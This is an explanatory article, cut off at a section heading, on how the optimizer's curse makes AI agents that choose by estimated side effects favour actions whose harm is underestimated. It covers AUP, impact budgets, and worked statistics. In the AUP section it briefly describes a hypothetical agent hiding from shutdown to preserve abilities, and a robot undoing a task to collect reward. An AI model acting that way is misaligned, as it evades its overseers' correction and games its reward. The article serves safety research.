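# The optimizer's curse in impact penalties: why choosing by estimated side effects favours actions whose harm is underestimated

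## What are impact penalties and the optimizer's curse?

An impact penalty is a part of an AI agent's objective that lowers an action's score the more the action changes the world beyond what the task requires. Designers add it to keep the agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. The optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis, is the tendency of an option chosen for its best estimated value to turn out worse than estimated. The curse applies to impact penalties because an agent can only estimate the impact of its actions and picks an action partly because its estimated impact is low.

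### Side effects and the penalised score

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In another, a self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and splash people on the pavement. Both machines do their task, perhaps even optimally given their models, but those models leave out something people care about.

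Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that each action can have many effects, so explicitly penalising every bad one is impractical. An impact measure is a function that instead scores how much an action changes the world beyond what its task requires, whatever form the change takes.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a parcel from the front door to the study. The shortest route runs past a shelf of vases, and the robot will knock some of them down. A second route follows a wall and leaves scuff marks on the paint. A third goes through an empty corridor and is slow but harmless. Each route has a task value U, which is higher for a quicker delivery, and a true impact I, which is what the impact measure would give if the robot could compute it without error. The designer chooses a weight λ, and the robot takes the route with the highest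 value of U − λI. The figures below are invented.

| Route | Task value U | True impact I | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the vases | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Along the wall | 9 | 1.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Empty corridor | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The penalty weight λ is the amount of task value the designer will give up to avoid one unit of impact. Without a penalty, the robot breaks vases. At λ = 1 it scuffs the wall, and at λ = 2 it takes the corridor.

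The table assumes that the robot knows the true impact. In practice it has an estimated impact, written Î, and the score that it can compute is

U − λÎ.

Suppose λ is 1 and a blurred camera image leads the robot to estimate the impact of the route past the vases at 2 instead of 5, while its other two estimates are correct. That route now scores 8, which beats 7.5, so the robot takes it. The underestimate, defined as the chosen action's true impact minus its estimated impact, is 3.

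Scores of this form also appear outside the side-effects literature. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action's utility is its outcome minus β times its harm rate, where β is the penalty weight, like λ. The harm rate compares the action with a reference action, for example surgery with a less invasive option for early-stage patients. Most impact measures also need a point of comparison. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects typically penalise deviations from a baseline, often inaction. Inaction therefore usually has a penalty of zero.

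*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), which calls impact penalties "impact regularizers", points out that impact can be neutral or even positive. A penalty based only on the size of a change cannot distinguish a chemical reaction that produces toxic waste from one that produces harmless waste.

### Attainable utility preservation

The main example of an impact measure below is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency* for agents whose reward function may be wrong. Designers can correct a reward function after they see a mistake, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. Such damage interferes with many goals at once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. AUP therefore measures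 impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. These need not include the goal the designers intend, and can even be generated at random.

The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and the sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. The quantity Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a now and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. Each term is thus the change in what the agent could attain on one auxiliary goal by acting instead of waiting. Because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, Turner and his co-authors divide by a scale, for which their default is

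SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the full objective becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the task itself. In the terms of the parcel robot, R takes the place of U and the ratio takes the place of I.

In an invented example, an agent has three auxiliary goals and could attain 4, 5 and 3 on them if it did nothing now. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could attain 4, 2 and 4. The absolute changes are 0, 3 and 1, so the penalty is 4. Dividing this by the scale of 12 gives one third. With λ = 0.6, the agent subtracts 0.2 from the task reward, so if the push earns a reward of 1, its score is 0.8.

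The third goal became easier to reach in this case, and the change still counted against the action. This was deliberate, because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can hide in the factory and keep abilities it would have lost by doing nothing. A penalty on absolute change penalizes hiding, while a penalty on losses alone would not.

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's incentives. If the penalty compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has an incentive to put the vase back after collecting its reward, so that it breaks as it would have done anyway. Turner and colleagues instead compare acting with not acting at each time step, which removes this incentive and ensures that doing nothing incurs no penalty.

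The weight λ can be too high as well as too low. In the test environments, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more auxiliary reward. Every Qᵢ was therefore zero after the final move, which made the penalty equal to the scale and the reward for finishing 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

In these experiments the agent learned the functions Qᵢ by trial and error, so the ratio in the formula is an estimated impact, Î, until learning is complete. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges in the long run, but this does not rule out errors before then. AUP agents avoided side effects in small gridworlds. In the larger environments of the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used only one randomly generated auxiliary reward.

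Neither AUP nor the parcel robot's score limits impact, since a large enough task value can outweigh any impact. A designer who wants a limit can instead set an impact budget and have the agent maximise U among the actions whose estimated impact is within it. If the budget is 3 and the parcel robot's estimates are correct, it can choose the wall or the corridor, and it takes the wall. The general framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises reward while satisfying constraints. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the reverse, in which the agent minimises side effects while keeping the loss of task value within a limit.

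A budget still depends on estimates. With the blurred camera image, the route past the vases has an estimated impact of 2, which is under the cap of 3, so the agent chooses it for its task value of 10.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision maker who receives an analysis of several alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. An alternative's "true value" is the value that an analysis would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. Finding the true values might cost millions, while a real study might cost $50,000 and yield only estimates. The "postdecision surprise" is the value the chosen alternative delivers minus its estimated value, and a negative surprise is a disappointment.

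Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each is correct on average. The decision maker picks the alternative with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. Since that alternative is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The expected disappointment scales with the standard deviation of the errors, so a standard deviation of $1 million would give an expected disappointment of about $850,000.

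The figure 0.85 is the expected maximum for three draws. The expected maximum, written mₙ, is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). It is 0 for one draw and 2.51 for a hundred.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero for a given option, so that many fresh estimates of the same option would centre on the true value. Smith and Winkler stress that the disappointment arises even when every estimate meets this condition. It does not follow that the choice was a poor one. In a blog post on the subject, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman puts the fault in the naive estimate, which is too optimistic, and not in the decision. The three-alternative example bears him out, because no other choice would have done better. In other cases, such as the robot that went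 past the vases, an error in the estimate also changes the choice for the worse. (Gelman had worked on the same problem with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, independently of Smith and Winkler. Their paper, under the title "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", appeared a year later and attracted three citations in almost 20 years.)

Smith and Winkler describe three equal alternatives as, in a sense, the worst possible case. They also tried three alternatives with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment shrinks as the gap Δ widens. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in that simulation, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2. The curse therefore fades more slowly than the original paper suggested. The figure of 0.85 for equal alternatives is unchanged. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the uncorrected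 page, so readers may still see the old figures.

The optimizer's curse is related to an older idea, the winner's curse in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces that idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who observed in 1971 that the firm that wins a drilling tract is often the one whose experts overestimated its value most.

### From disappointing value to extra harm

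Smith and Winkler's decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, and so tends to overestimate that value. An impact penalty makes an agent favour actions with low estimated harm, so it tends to underestimate the harm of the action it chooses. A similar error occurs in auctions for construction contracts, where the lowest bid wins. A reader's comment under Gelman's post says that the low bidder has probably underestimated the cost and stands to lose money. Thaler reports laboratory auctions of this type, by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, in which bidders lost money in both small and larger groups. Managers from construction firms did no better than students.

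For an agent, the relation between the two impact figures is

Î = I + ε,

where ε is noise: estimation error that averages zero for each action taken alone. Its standard deviation, σ, tells how far a typical estimate lies from the truth. Noise differs from the spread of the options, which concerns real differences between the actions. The spread of true impact, τ, is the standard deviation of I across the available actions, and the spread of task value, u, is the same quantity for U. In the parcel robot's table τ is about 2.1 and u about 1.2. Smith and Winkler's three equal alternatives have no spread at all, only noise.

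The same example works for harm. Suppose the robot has three routes with equal task value and a true impact of 10 each, and its impact estimates are unbiased, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 2. The robot takes the route with the lowest estimated impact. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lowest of three draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, just as the highest is 0.85 above it. The estimate for the chosen route therefore averages about 8.3, so the robot does on average about 1.7 units more damage to the house than its score allowed for.

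## Why does choosing the best-scoring action favour underestimated harm?

An impact estimate can be correct on average for every action and still be too low, on average, for the action that the agent chooses. A low estimate improves an action's score, so the agent chooses actions whose harm it underestimated more often than actions whose harm it overestimated.

### How selection biases an unbiased estimate

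Suppose the parcel robot has two routes with equal task value and a true impact of 10 each. Its estimate for each route is either 8 or 12 with equal probability, so each estimate is unbiased. The two errors are independent, so there are four equally likely cases. The robot takes the route with the lower estimate and picks at random if the estimates are equal.

| Estimate for route A | Estimate for route B | Route taken | Estimate for the route taken |
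|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | A or B | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | A | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | B | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | A or B | 12 |

The last column averages 9, but the robot always causes an impact of 10. The average underestimate is 1.

Over all four cases, the estimate for route A averages 10, as it should. However, the robot takes route A three times in four when its estimate is 8, and one time in four when its estimate is 12. So the estimate averages 9 when the robot takes route A and 11 when it rejects it.

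The same reasoning gives an exact formula for any action. Let C equal 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 if it does not. Then

average underestimate when taken = −Cov(ε, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is negative here because the action is more likely to win when its error ε is low. For route A the covariance is −0.5 and the probability of being taken is 0.5, which again gives an underestimate of 1.

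If the errors don't affect which action is chosen, the covariance is zero and the bias disappears. For example, if one badly calibrated camera moves the robot's two estimates up or down together, the robot always chooses at random, and the estimate for its route averages 10. Smith and Winkler make this point with a similar two-option example, which Ben-Haim reprints. Smith and Winkler expect estimates to be positively correlated in practice because they often share inputs, and this correlation reduces the disappointment.

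Estimates are "unbiased" if, for any given true impact, they are correct on average. But an agent making a decision knows the estimates and doesn't know the true impact. Smith and Winkler, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, regard "proper conditioning" as the central issue, meaning that the decision maker should work with what is likely to be true given the estimates.

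### The minimum inequality

The bias does not depend on the numbers in the example. Let a* be the action with the lowest true impact and â the action with the lowest estimated impact. The proof takes two lines:

1. Î(â) ≤ Î(a*), because no action has a lower estimate than â.
2. Averaging over the noise, E[Î(â)] ≤ E[Î(a*)] = I(a*), because the estimate for a* is unbiased.

The expected minimum of the estimates is therefore at most the minimum of the true values. The true impact of â cannot be lower than I(a*), so the expected underestimate is zero or more. Ben-Haim gives the corresponding proof for the highest of several values, and *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) uses the same argument in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The proof requires only that each estimate is unbiased, so the errors can have any distribution and can be correlated.

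The result also follows from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of curved functions. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the inequality to decisions that minimise an estimated loss, and harm is likewise a quantity to minimise.

The underestimate is zero only if every action with the lowest true impact is certain to have the lowest estimate as well. If noise can ever give another action a lower estimate, the expected minimum is strictly too low. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the corresponding condition for a maximum. Van Hasselt also reports that for many common families of distributions, including the normal, no method of estimating the true maximum is unbiased in every case. Both results carry over to a minimum, because changing the sign of every value turns one problem into the other.

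In the previous section's example, with three actions of true impact 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the chosen action's estimate averaged 8.3. With ten such actions it averages 6.9, because the lowest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen action's true impact is 10 in both cases.

The inequality also applies to the full score, U − λÎ. If the agent knows U exactly and each impact estimate is unbiased, each score is an unbiased estimate of U − λI. The highest score is then too high on average, by the same proof with the signs reversed. Because U contains no error, the excess equals λ times the underestimate of impact. The expected underestimate for the chosen action therefore cannot be negative, whatever the task values are.

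### Choosing under an impact budget

An impact budget produces the same bias in a different way. An action can fall within the budget because its true impact is low or because its estimate is too low.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions to choose from. Of these, 900 are harmful, with a true impact of 10, and 100 are mild, with a true impact of 2. The noise in the impact estimates is normal with a standard deviation of 4, and the designer caps estimated impact at 4. With perfect estimates, the cap would exclude all the harmful actions and allow all the mild ones.

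With noisy estimates, a harmful action passes if its error is −6 or lower, which is 1.5 standard deviations below zero. A mild action passes if its error is +2 or lower, which is half a standard deviation above zero.

| Type of action | Number | True impact | Chance of passing | Expected number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 10 | 6.7% | 60 |
| Mild | 100 | 2 | 69% | 69 |

The cap excludes 93% of the harmful actions, yet about 46.5% of the actions that pass are harmful. The people in the house need to know the second percentage, which depends on how common harmful actions were to begin with as well as on the share of them that the cap excludes.

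The cap reduces the danger, since 90% of the actions were harmful before the agent applied it. But the actions that pass have an average true impact of 5.7, above the cap, and an average estimated impact of only about 1. The harmful actions that pass have an average estimate of 2.2 and a true impact of 10. Lowering the cap to 2 would reduce the harmful share to 29% but also exclude half of the mild actions.

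The agent then takes the admitted action with the highest task value. If task value is unrelated to impact, the agent takes a harmful action a little less than half the time. If harmful actions tend to be more useful, as the quick route past the vases is, the agent takes them more often.

This bias can occur even when the agent doesn't compare actions. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever a decision maker accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. He considers this more general than either the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. An impact budget reverses the direction of the bias, since the agent accepts an action because its estimate is below a threshold. If the agent accepts a harmful action considered on its own, the estimate must have been at least 6 too low.

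### Wrong forecasts and wrong choices

An agent can underestimate an action's impact and still be right to choose it. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate forecast errors from wrong choices in their study of companies that test several treatments and deploy the one with the best result. They call the loss from a wrong choice regret. For impact, regret is the true impact of the chosen action minus the lowest true impact among the available actions.

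They link the quantities with an identity, which for impact becomes

I(â) − Î(â) = [I(a*) − Î(â)] + [I(â) − I(a*)].

The left side is the underestimate. The first bracket is the gap between the winning estimate and the lowest true impact, and the second is the regret. Suppose two routes have true impacts of 4 and 6, and the robot estimates them at 5 and 3. It takes the second route, whose impact it underestimated by 3. The gap accounts for 1 of this and the regret for 2, because the first route would have done 2 units less damage.

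Large forecast errors often occur where the choice matters least. Disappointment is highest when the three alternatives are equally good, but then a different choice would gain nothing. As the alternatives move apart, the disappointment shrinks and the decision maker picks the best one more often. Smith and Winkler put the probability of picking the best one at 73% when neighbouring alternatives are one standard deviation of noise apart. At three standard deviations, the probability is 98% and the disappointment is only 0.07.

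Choosing the action with the lowest estimated impact can be right even when the forecast is wrong. Suppose that only impact matters, and that before making its estimates the agent has no reason to expect one action to be more harmful than another. If true impacts are normally distributed, and the noise is normal and equally large for every action, a lower estimate always means a lower expected true impact. A careful agent would raise the very low estimates, but their order would not change, so the action with the lowest estimate would still be the best pick. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on a term coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes the equivalent result that, when two normal variables are positively correlated, choosing the highest value of the observable one is the best way to get a high value of the other.

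Some readers conclude that the optimizer's curse is irrelevant to AI safety. In a comment under *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, one of them imagines an AI system that can tell which of two options is better but not how good either is. The system makes no forecast, so its results cannot fall short of one, but it would take the same actions as an ordinary system with the same goal. The commenter cares about the system's actions and their results, not its forecasts.

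The argument works when the ranking is right. A ranking based on U − λÎ can be wrong because it depends on the sizes of the impact estimates as well as their order. Suppose true impacts average 10 across the available routes, and both true impacts and errors are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of the distance between an estimate and 10 is then error, so a route with an estimate of 7 has an expected true impact of 8.5. The table shows four options at λ = 1.

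| Option | Task value U | Estimated impact Î | Score | Expected true impact | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 11 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Route B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Route C | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot chooses between routes A and B, it takes B, although A is better on average. It gives up 2 units of task value to reduce impact by an estimated 3, and half of that reduction is likely to be error. If it chooses between route C and inaction, it takes route C and on average does more harm than the delivery is worth. A system that only ranked the options by their scores would make the same two mistakes without forecasting anything.

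Inaction is a special case because its impact is usually zero by definition. The agent compares a noisy estimate with an exact figure, so an underestimate can make it act when it should have done nothing. Berman and her colleagues' "champion-challenger" tests are similar in that a company compares new treatments with a well-tested default and needs to know whether the winner's advantage justifies the cost of switching. An impact cap is also an exact figure, and in the budget example 60 harmful actions passed it because their estimates were too low. The agent can also choose wrongly when some estimates are noisier than others, because the action with the noisiest estimate has the best chance of looking much safer than it is.

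A wrong impact estimate can matter even when the agent chooses the right action, because a designer may use the estimate to decide whether the agent can work without supervision or how much money to set aside for repairs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true effect of zero, so no choice can be wrong. But if the analyst evaluates the chosen policy with the same model that selected it, the policy will appear to produce a gain.

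### Why the errors do not cancel over many decisions

Unbiased errors cancel over all the estimates that the agent makes, but the agent carries out only the actions it chooses. The estimates for rejected actions tend to be too high, and these errors can't offset the underestimated harm of the actions the agent carries out. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* addresses the common objection that errors should cancel over many decisions, presenting it as the reasonable expectation before explaining why it fails.

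In the example with two routes, the estimate averages 9 for the route the robot takes and 11 for the one it rejects, which together average 10. Over 1,000 deliveries, the estimates for the routes taken add up to about 9,000, while the actual impact is 10,000. Chance typically moves this difference of 1,000 by only about 55 in either direction. With more deliveries, the average underestimate therefore settles closer to 1 rather than shrinking to zero.

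Companies that run many online experiments can overestimate the experiments' overall impact if they add up the effects of only the statistically significant ones. Lee and Shen showed this in 2018, according to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments. The same selection problem would make an agent's running total of its estimated side effects too low.

A designer who compared the robot's estimated total of 9,000 with the actual 10,000 might conclude that its camera gives low readings, and add 1 to every estimate. That would correct the total. But each route's estimates would now average 11 instead of the correct 10, and the robot would still make the same choices.

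## How fast does the underestimate grow with the number of options and the noise?

The underestimate grows slowly with the number of options and much faster with the noise. In the example below, increasing the number of actions from ten to a thousand about doubles the amount by which the agent underestimates the impact of its choice. Doubling the noise nearly triples that amount.

### The size in the normal model

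Suppose an agent has n actions to choose from. Task value U, true impact I and error ε are independent of each other and from one action to the next, and all are normally distributed, with standard deviations u, τ and σ. (Independence means that useful actions are no more harmful than others, which often isn't true.) The agent takes the action with the highest score, U − λÎ. The average underestimate follows in three steps:

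1. The score is the sum of three independent parts: U, −λI and −λε. Their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the score is s = √(u² + λ²(τ² + σ²)).
2. The highest of the n scores is on average mₙ × s above the mean score.
3. When the parts are normal and independent, each part accounts for a share of this excess equal to its share of the variance. The share of the noise is λ²σ²/s², so noise adds λ²σ²mₙ/s to the winning score. Dividing by λ converts this from units of score to units of impact.

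The result is

average underestimate = λσ² × mₙ / √(u² + λ²(τ² + σ²)).

If only impact counts, because all actions are equally useful or λ is very large, this becomes

average underestimate = σ² × mₙ / √(τ² + σ²).

If the actions are also equally harmful, τ is zero and the underestimate is σ × mₙ. Smith and Winkler described this case of equal alternatives, and the table that Ben-Haim reprints gives a disappointment of 1.03 standard deviations for four alternatives.

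Suppose u, τ, σ and λ all equal 1, so that the three parts of the score have equal variances. With 100 actions, the winning score is on average 4.34 above the mean, and each part contributes a third of that, or 1.45. On average, the chosen action is therefore 1.45 units more useful and 1.45 units less harmful than the mean, and its impact estimate is 1.45 units too low. Its estimated impact is 2.90 units below the mean, and half of that difference is estimation error.

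The table shows the underestimate for three noise levels, with u, τ and λ still equal to 1. These figures, like the other worked figures in this section without a named source, come from direct calculation.

| Number of actions n | Expected maximum mₙ | Underestimate at σ = 0.5 | Underestimate at σ = 1 | Underestimate at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 1.45 | 4.09 |
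| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.54 | 1.87 | 5.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.64 | 2.22 | 6.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.81 | 2.81 | 7.94 |

When the noise σ is 1, going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies the underestimate by about 2.1. Doubling σ to 2 multiplies it by about 2.8, whatever the number of actions. An agent choosing among 10 actions with σ = 2 underestimates harm by more than one choosing among 10,000 actions with σ = 1.

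Noise has this effect because it enters the calculation twice. Doubling σ raises the standard deviation of the score from 1.73 to 2.45, so the winning score is further above the mean. It also raises the share of the variance due to noise from one third to two thirds, so more of the winner's lead is error. Doubling the noise nearly quadruples the underestimate when noise is small compared with the real differences between actions, but only about doubles it when noise is already the main reason that scores differ.

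The underestimate also grows with the penalty weight λ. With 100 actions and the other quantities at 1, it is 0.25 at λ = 0.1, 1.45 at λ = 1 and 1.77 at λ = 10, which is close to its upper limit. Raising λ makes the agent choose more by estimated impact, and so more by the errors in those estimates. A heavier penalty still makes the agent safer in this model, because the true impact of the chosen action falls as λ rises, even though the agent underestimates that impact by more.

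### Why extra options add so little

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. The probability of a draw more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among n draws, the largest will be somewhere near the level that one draw in n exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives

t = √(2 ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To double this figure, the agent must raise the number of options to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

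The same expression is an upper bound on mₙ. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof. If M is the largest of the draws X₁, …, Xₙ, then for any δ > 0, e^(δM) is at most the sum of the terms e^(δXᵢ). For normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected value of that sum is n × e^(σ²δ²/2). Applying Jensen's inequality and taking logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/δ + σ²δ/2. This bound is smallest when δ = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

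The proof does not require the draws to be independent, so it gives a ceiling on the average underestimate for any agent whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of at most σ, however those errors are related and however the agent chooses. The chosen action's underestimate cannot exceed the largest underestimate among all n actions, which averages at most σ√(2 ln n). For 1,000 actions, this is about 3.7σ.

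As an estimate of mₙ, the bound is poor for small n. It gives 2.15 for ten draws, where the correct figure is 1.54, and 5.26 for a million, where the correct figure is 4.86. No simple formula covers every n, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* recommends computing the values numerically and keeping them in a lookup table. For quick checks, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

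mₙ ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

for n between 2 and 100 million. It gives 2.50 for 100 draws, against a correct figure of 2.51.

How slowly the underestimate grows also depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose that only impact counts, that all actions are equally harmful, and that the probability of a large underestimate falls exponentially with its size, which is slower than in the normal distribution. With the standard deviation still at 1, the average underestimate is 1.9 for 10 actions, 4.2 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000, compared with 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 for normal noise. If errors have a fixed maximum size, the underestimate levels off as it approaches that size. The robot whose estimates were always 2 too high or 2 too low could never underestimate by more than 2, even with a million routes.

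### Wider differences between the actions

Noise changes the choice less when the actions' true impacts differ widely, which is why the formula has τ in the denominator. With ten actions, a noise of 1 and a choice based only on estimated impact, the underestimate is 1.54 when all the actions are equally harmful, 1.09 at τ = 1 and 0.49 at τ = 3. A wide spread of task value also reduces the underestimate, because the agent then chooses mainly by usefulness.

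Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives shows the same pattern when the differences between true values are fixed. The table gives selected rows from their February 2007 correction, with the separation Δ in standard deviations of the noise.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
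| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A designer of an impact penalty could conclude from the published figures that the underestimate is nearly gone once actions differ by about one and a half times the noise. In the corrected figures, more than a third of it remains at that point.

Smith and Winkler attribute the wrong column to an error in their simulation model but don't describe the error. A direct calculation suggests that the model subtracted the true value of the best alternative from the winning estimate, when it should have subtracted the true value of the alternative chosen, and so left out the regret. The published figures match this explanation to within about 0.01. At Δ = 2, the winning estimate is on average 0.05 above the best true value and the regret averages 0.16, which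 add up to the corrected 0.21.

As the alternatives spread out, the expected disappointment shrinks faster if their true values are a fixed distance apart than if they are drawn at random. It is 0.07 at a fixed separation of Δ = 3, compared with 0.27 for three alternatives whose true values are normally distributed with a comparable spread (τ = 3). Random draws sometimes put two alternatives close together, and those cases account for most of the remaining disappointment. An agent that meets new sets of actions every day will also sometimes face close alternatives, so even a wide average spread doesn't remove the problem.

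Berman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of company experiments. The raw estimate for the winning treatment needed correcting when the treatments were similar, but it had less bias than any of the corrected estimates when they differed strongly.

### Noise that all actions share

The badly calibrated camera caused no bias because it moved both of the robot's estimates together. For errors that are only partly shared, *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits each error into a common part and a separate part. If the errors of any two actions have a correlation of ρ, which is zero or positive, the common part has variance ρσ² and the separate part has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part moves all the estimates together and averages zero over many decisions, so only the separate part belongs in the formula. In the example with 100 actions and all quantities at 1, the underestimate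 is 1.45 when the errors are independent, 0.79 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.17 at a correlation of 0.9.

Independent errors are therefore a pessimistic assumption. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, notes that for large n, the expected maximum of n normal variables is largest when they are independent.

Correlation between true impacts has the opposite effect to shared noise and makes the underestimate larger. If every route through the house disturbs the dog equally, this harm adds to the true impact of every route but doesn't help the robot tell them apart. The routes then differ less than the total variation in impact suggests, so noise has more influence on the choice. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö credit this result to Smith and Winkler in *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (2022).

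Shared noise can still lead to a bad choice when inaction is an option, because it does not change the zero impact of doing nothing. If the camera makes every route look safe, the robot may choose the best route on a day when it should not have gone. An impact budget has the same weakness, because the limit stays the same when the noise shifts the estimates.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

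So far every action has had the same noise. If the noise differs between actions, the agent tends to choose actions it knows little about. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goodness estimate biaser*, illustrates this with ten plans that an AI system can evaluate with low noise and ten that it can evaluate only with high noise.

Suppose an agent has five mild actions, each with a true impact of 10 and a noise of 2, and five harmful actions, each with a true impact of 40 and a noise of 30. It takes the action with the lowest estimated impact. The lowest estimate among the mild actions averages 7.7. Each harmful action has about a 14% chance of an estimate below that. With five harmful actions, the chance that at least one falls below it is about 53%, so the agent takes a harmful action slightly more than half the time. The average true impact of its choices is about 26, compared with 25 if it chose at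 random.

With only one action of each type, the harmful one would have the lower estimate 16% of the time. With fifty harmful actions and five mild ones, a harmful action has the lowest estimate more than 99.9% of the time. The extra options give the agent more chances to find an action whose harm is greatly underestimated, even though each individual estimate is as accurate as before.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and a reward model, which is a learned scoring function, is used to pick the highest-scoring one. Yano et al. assume that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal distributions. If the scores of incorrect answers vary more, an incorrect answer becomes almost certain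 to be picked as N grows, even if incorrect answers have a lower average score. As N grows, the result depends less on the averages and more on the standard deviations.

They also estimate the number of samples at which the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong. The formula comes from setting the two expected maxima equal and replacing mₙ with √(2 ln n). Yano and colleagues offer it as a rough scale. For the mild and harmful actions above, it gives a crossover at about two actions, which is too early because √(2 ln n) overstates mₙ when n is small. With the exact values of mₙ, the lowest harmful estimate falls below the lowest mild one, on average, when there are five actions of each type. If the harmful actions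 had a noise of 10 instead of 30, the crossover would come only at several thousand of each type.

Removing the average error from the estimates does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulate a choice among twenty alternatives, where higher values are better. Ten of them vary widely in true value and have fairly accurate estimates that are 2 units too high on average. The other ten are all close to average in true value but have very noisy estimates, with a standard deviation of 10 and almost no average error. The best alternative is probably one of the accurately estimated ones, but a noisy one is much more likely to have the highest estimate. When they correct the average errors, the true value of the chosen alternative falls by about 0.4, because the overestimate had made the accurately estimated alternatives more likely to be chosen.

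When a harmful action is chosen in the example with five actions of each type, its estimated impact averages about −10, although its true impact is 40. Normally distributed noise can push estimates below zero, but many impact measures cannot be negative. For those measures, describing errors as proportions of the true impact is more natural.

### Errors in proportion to the impact

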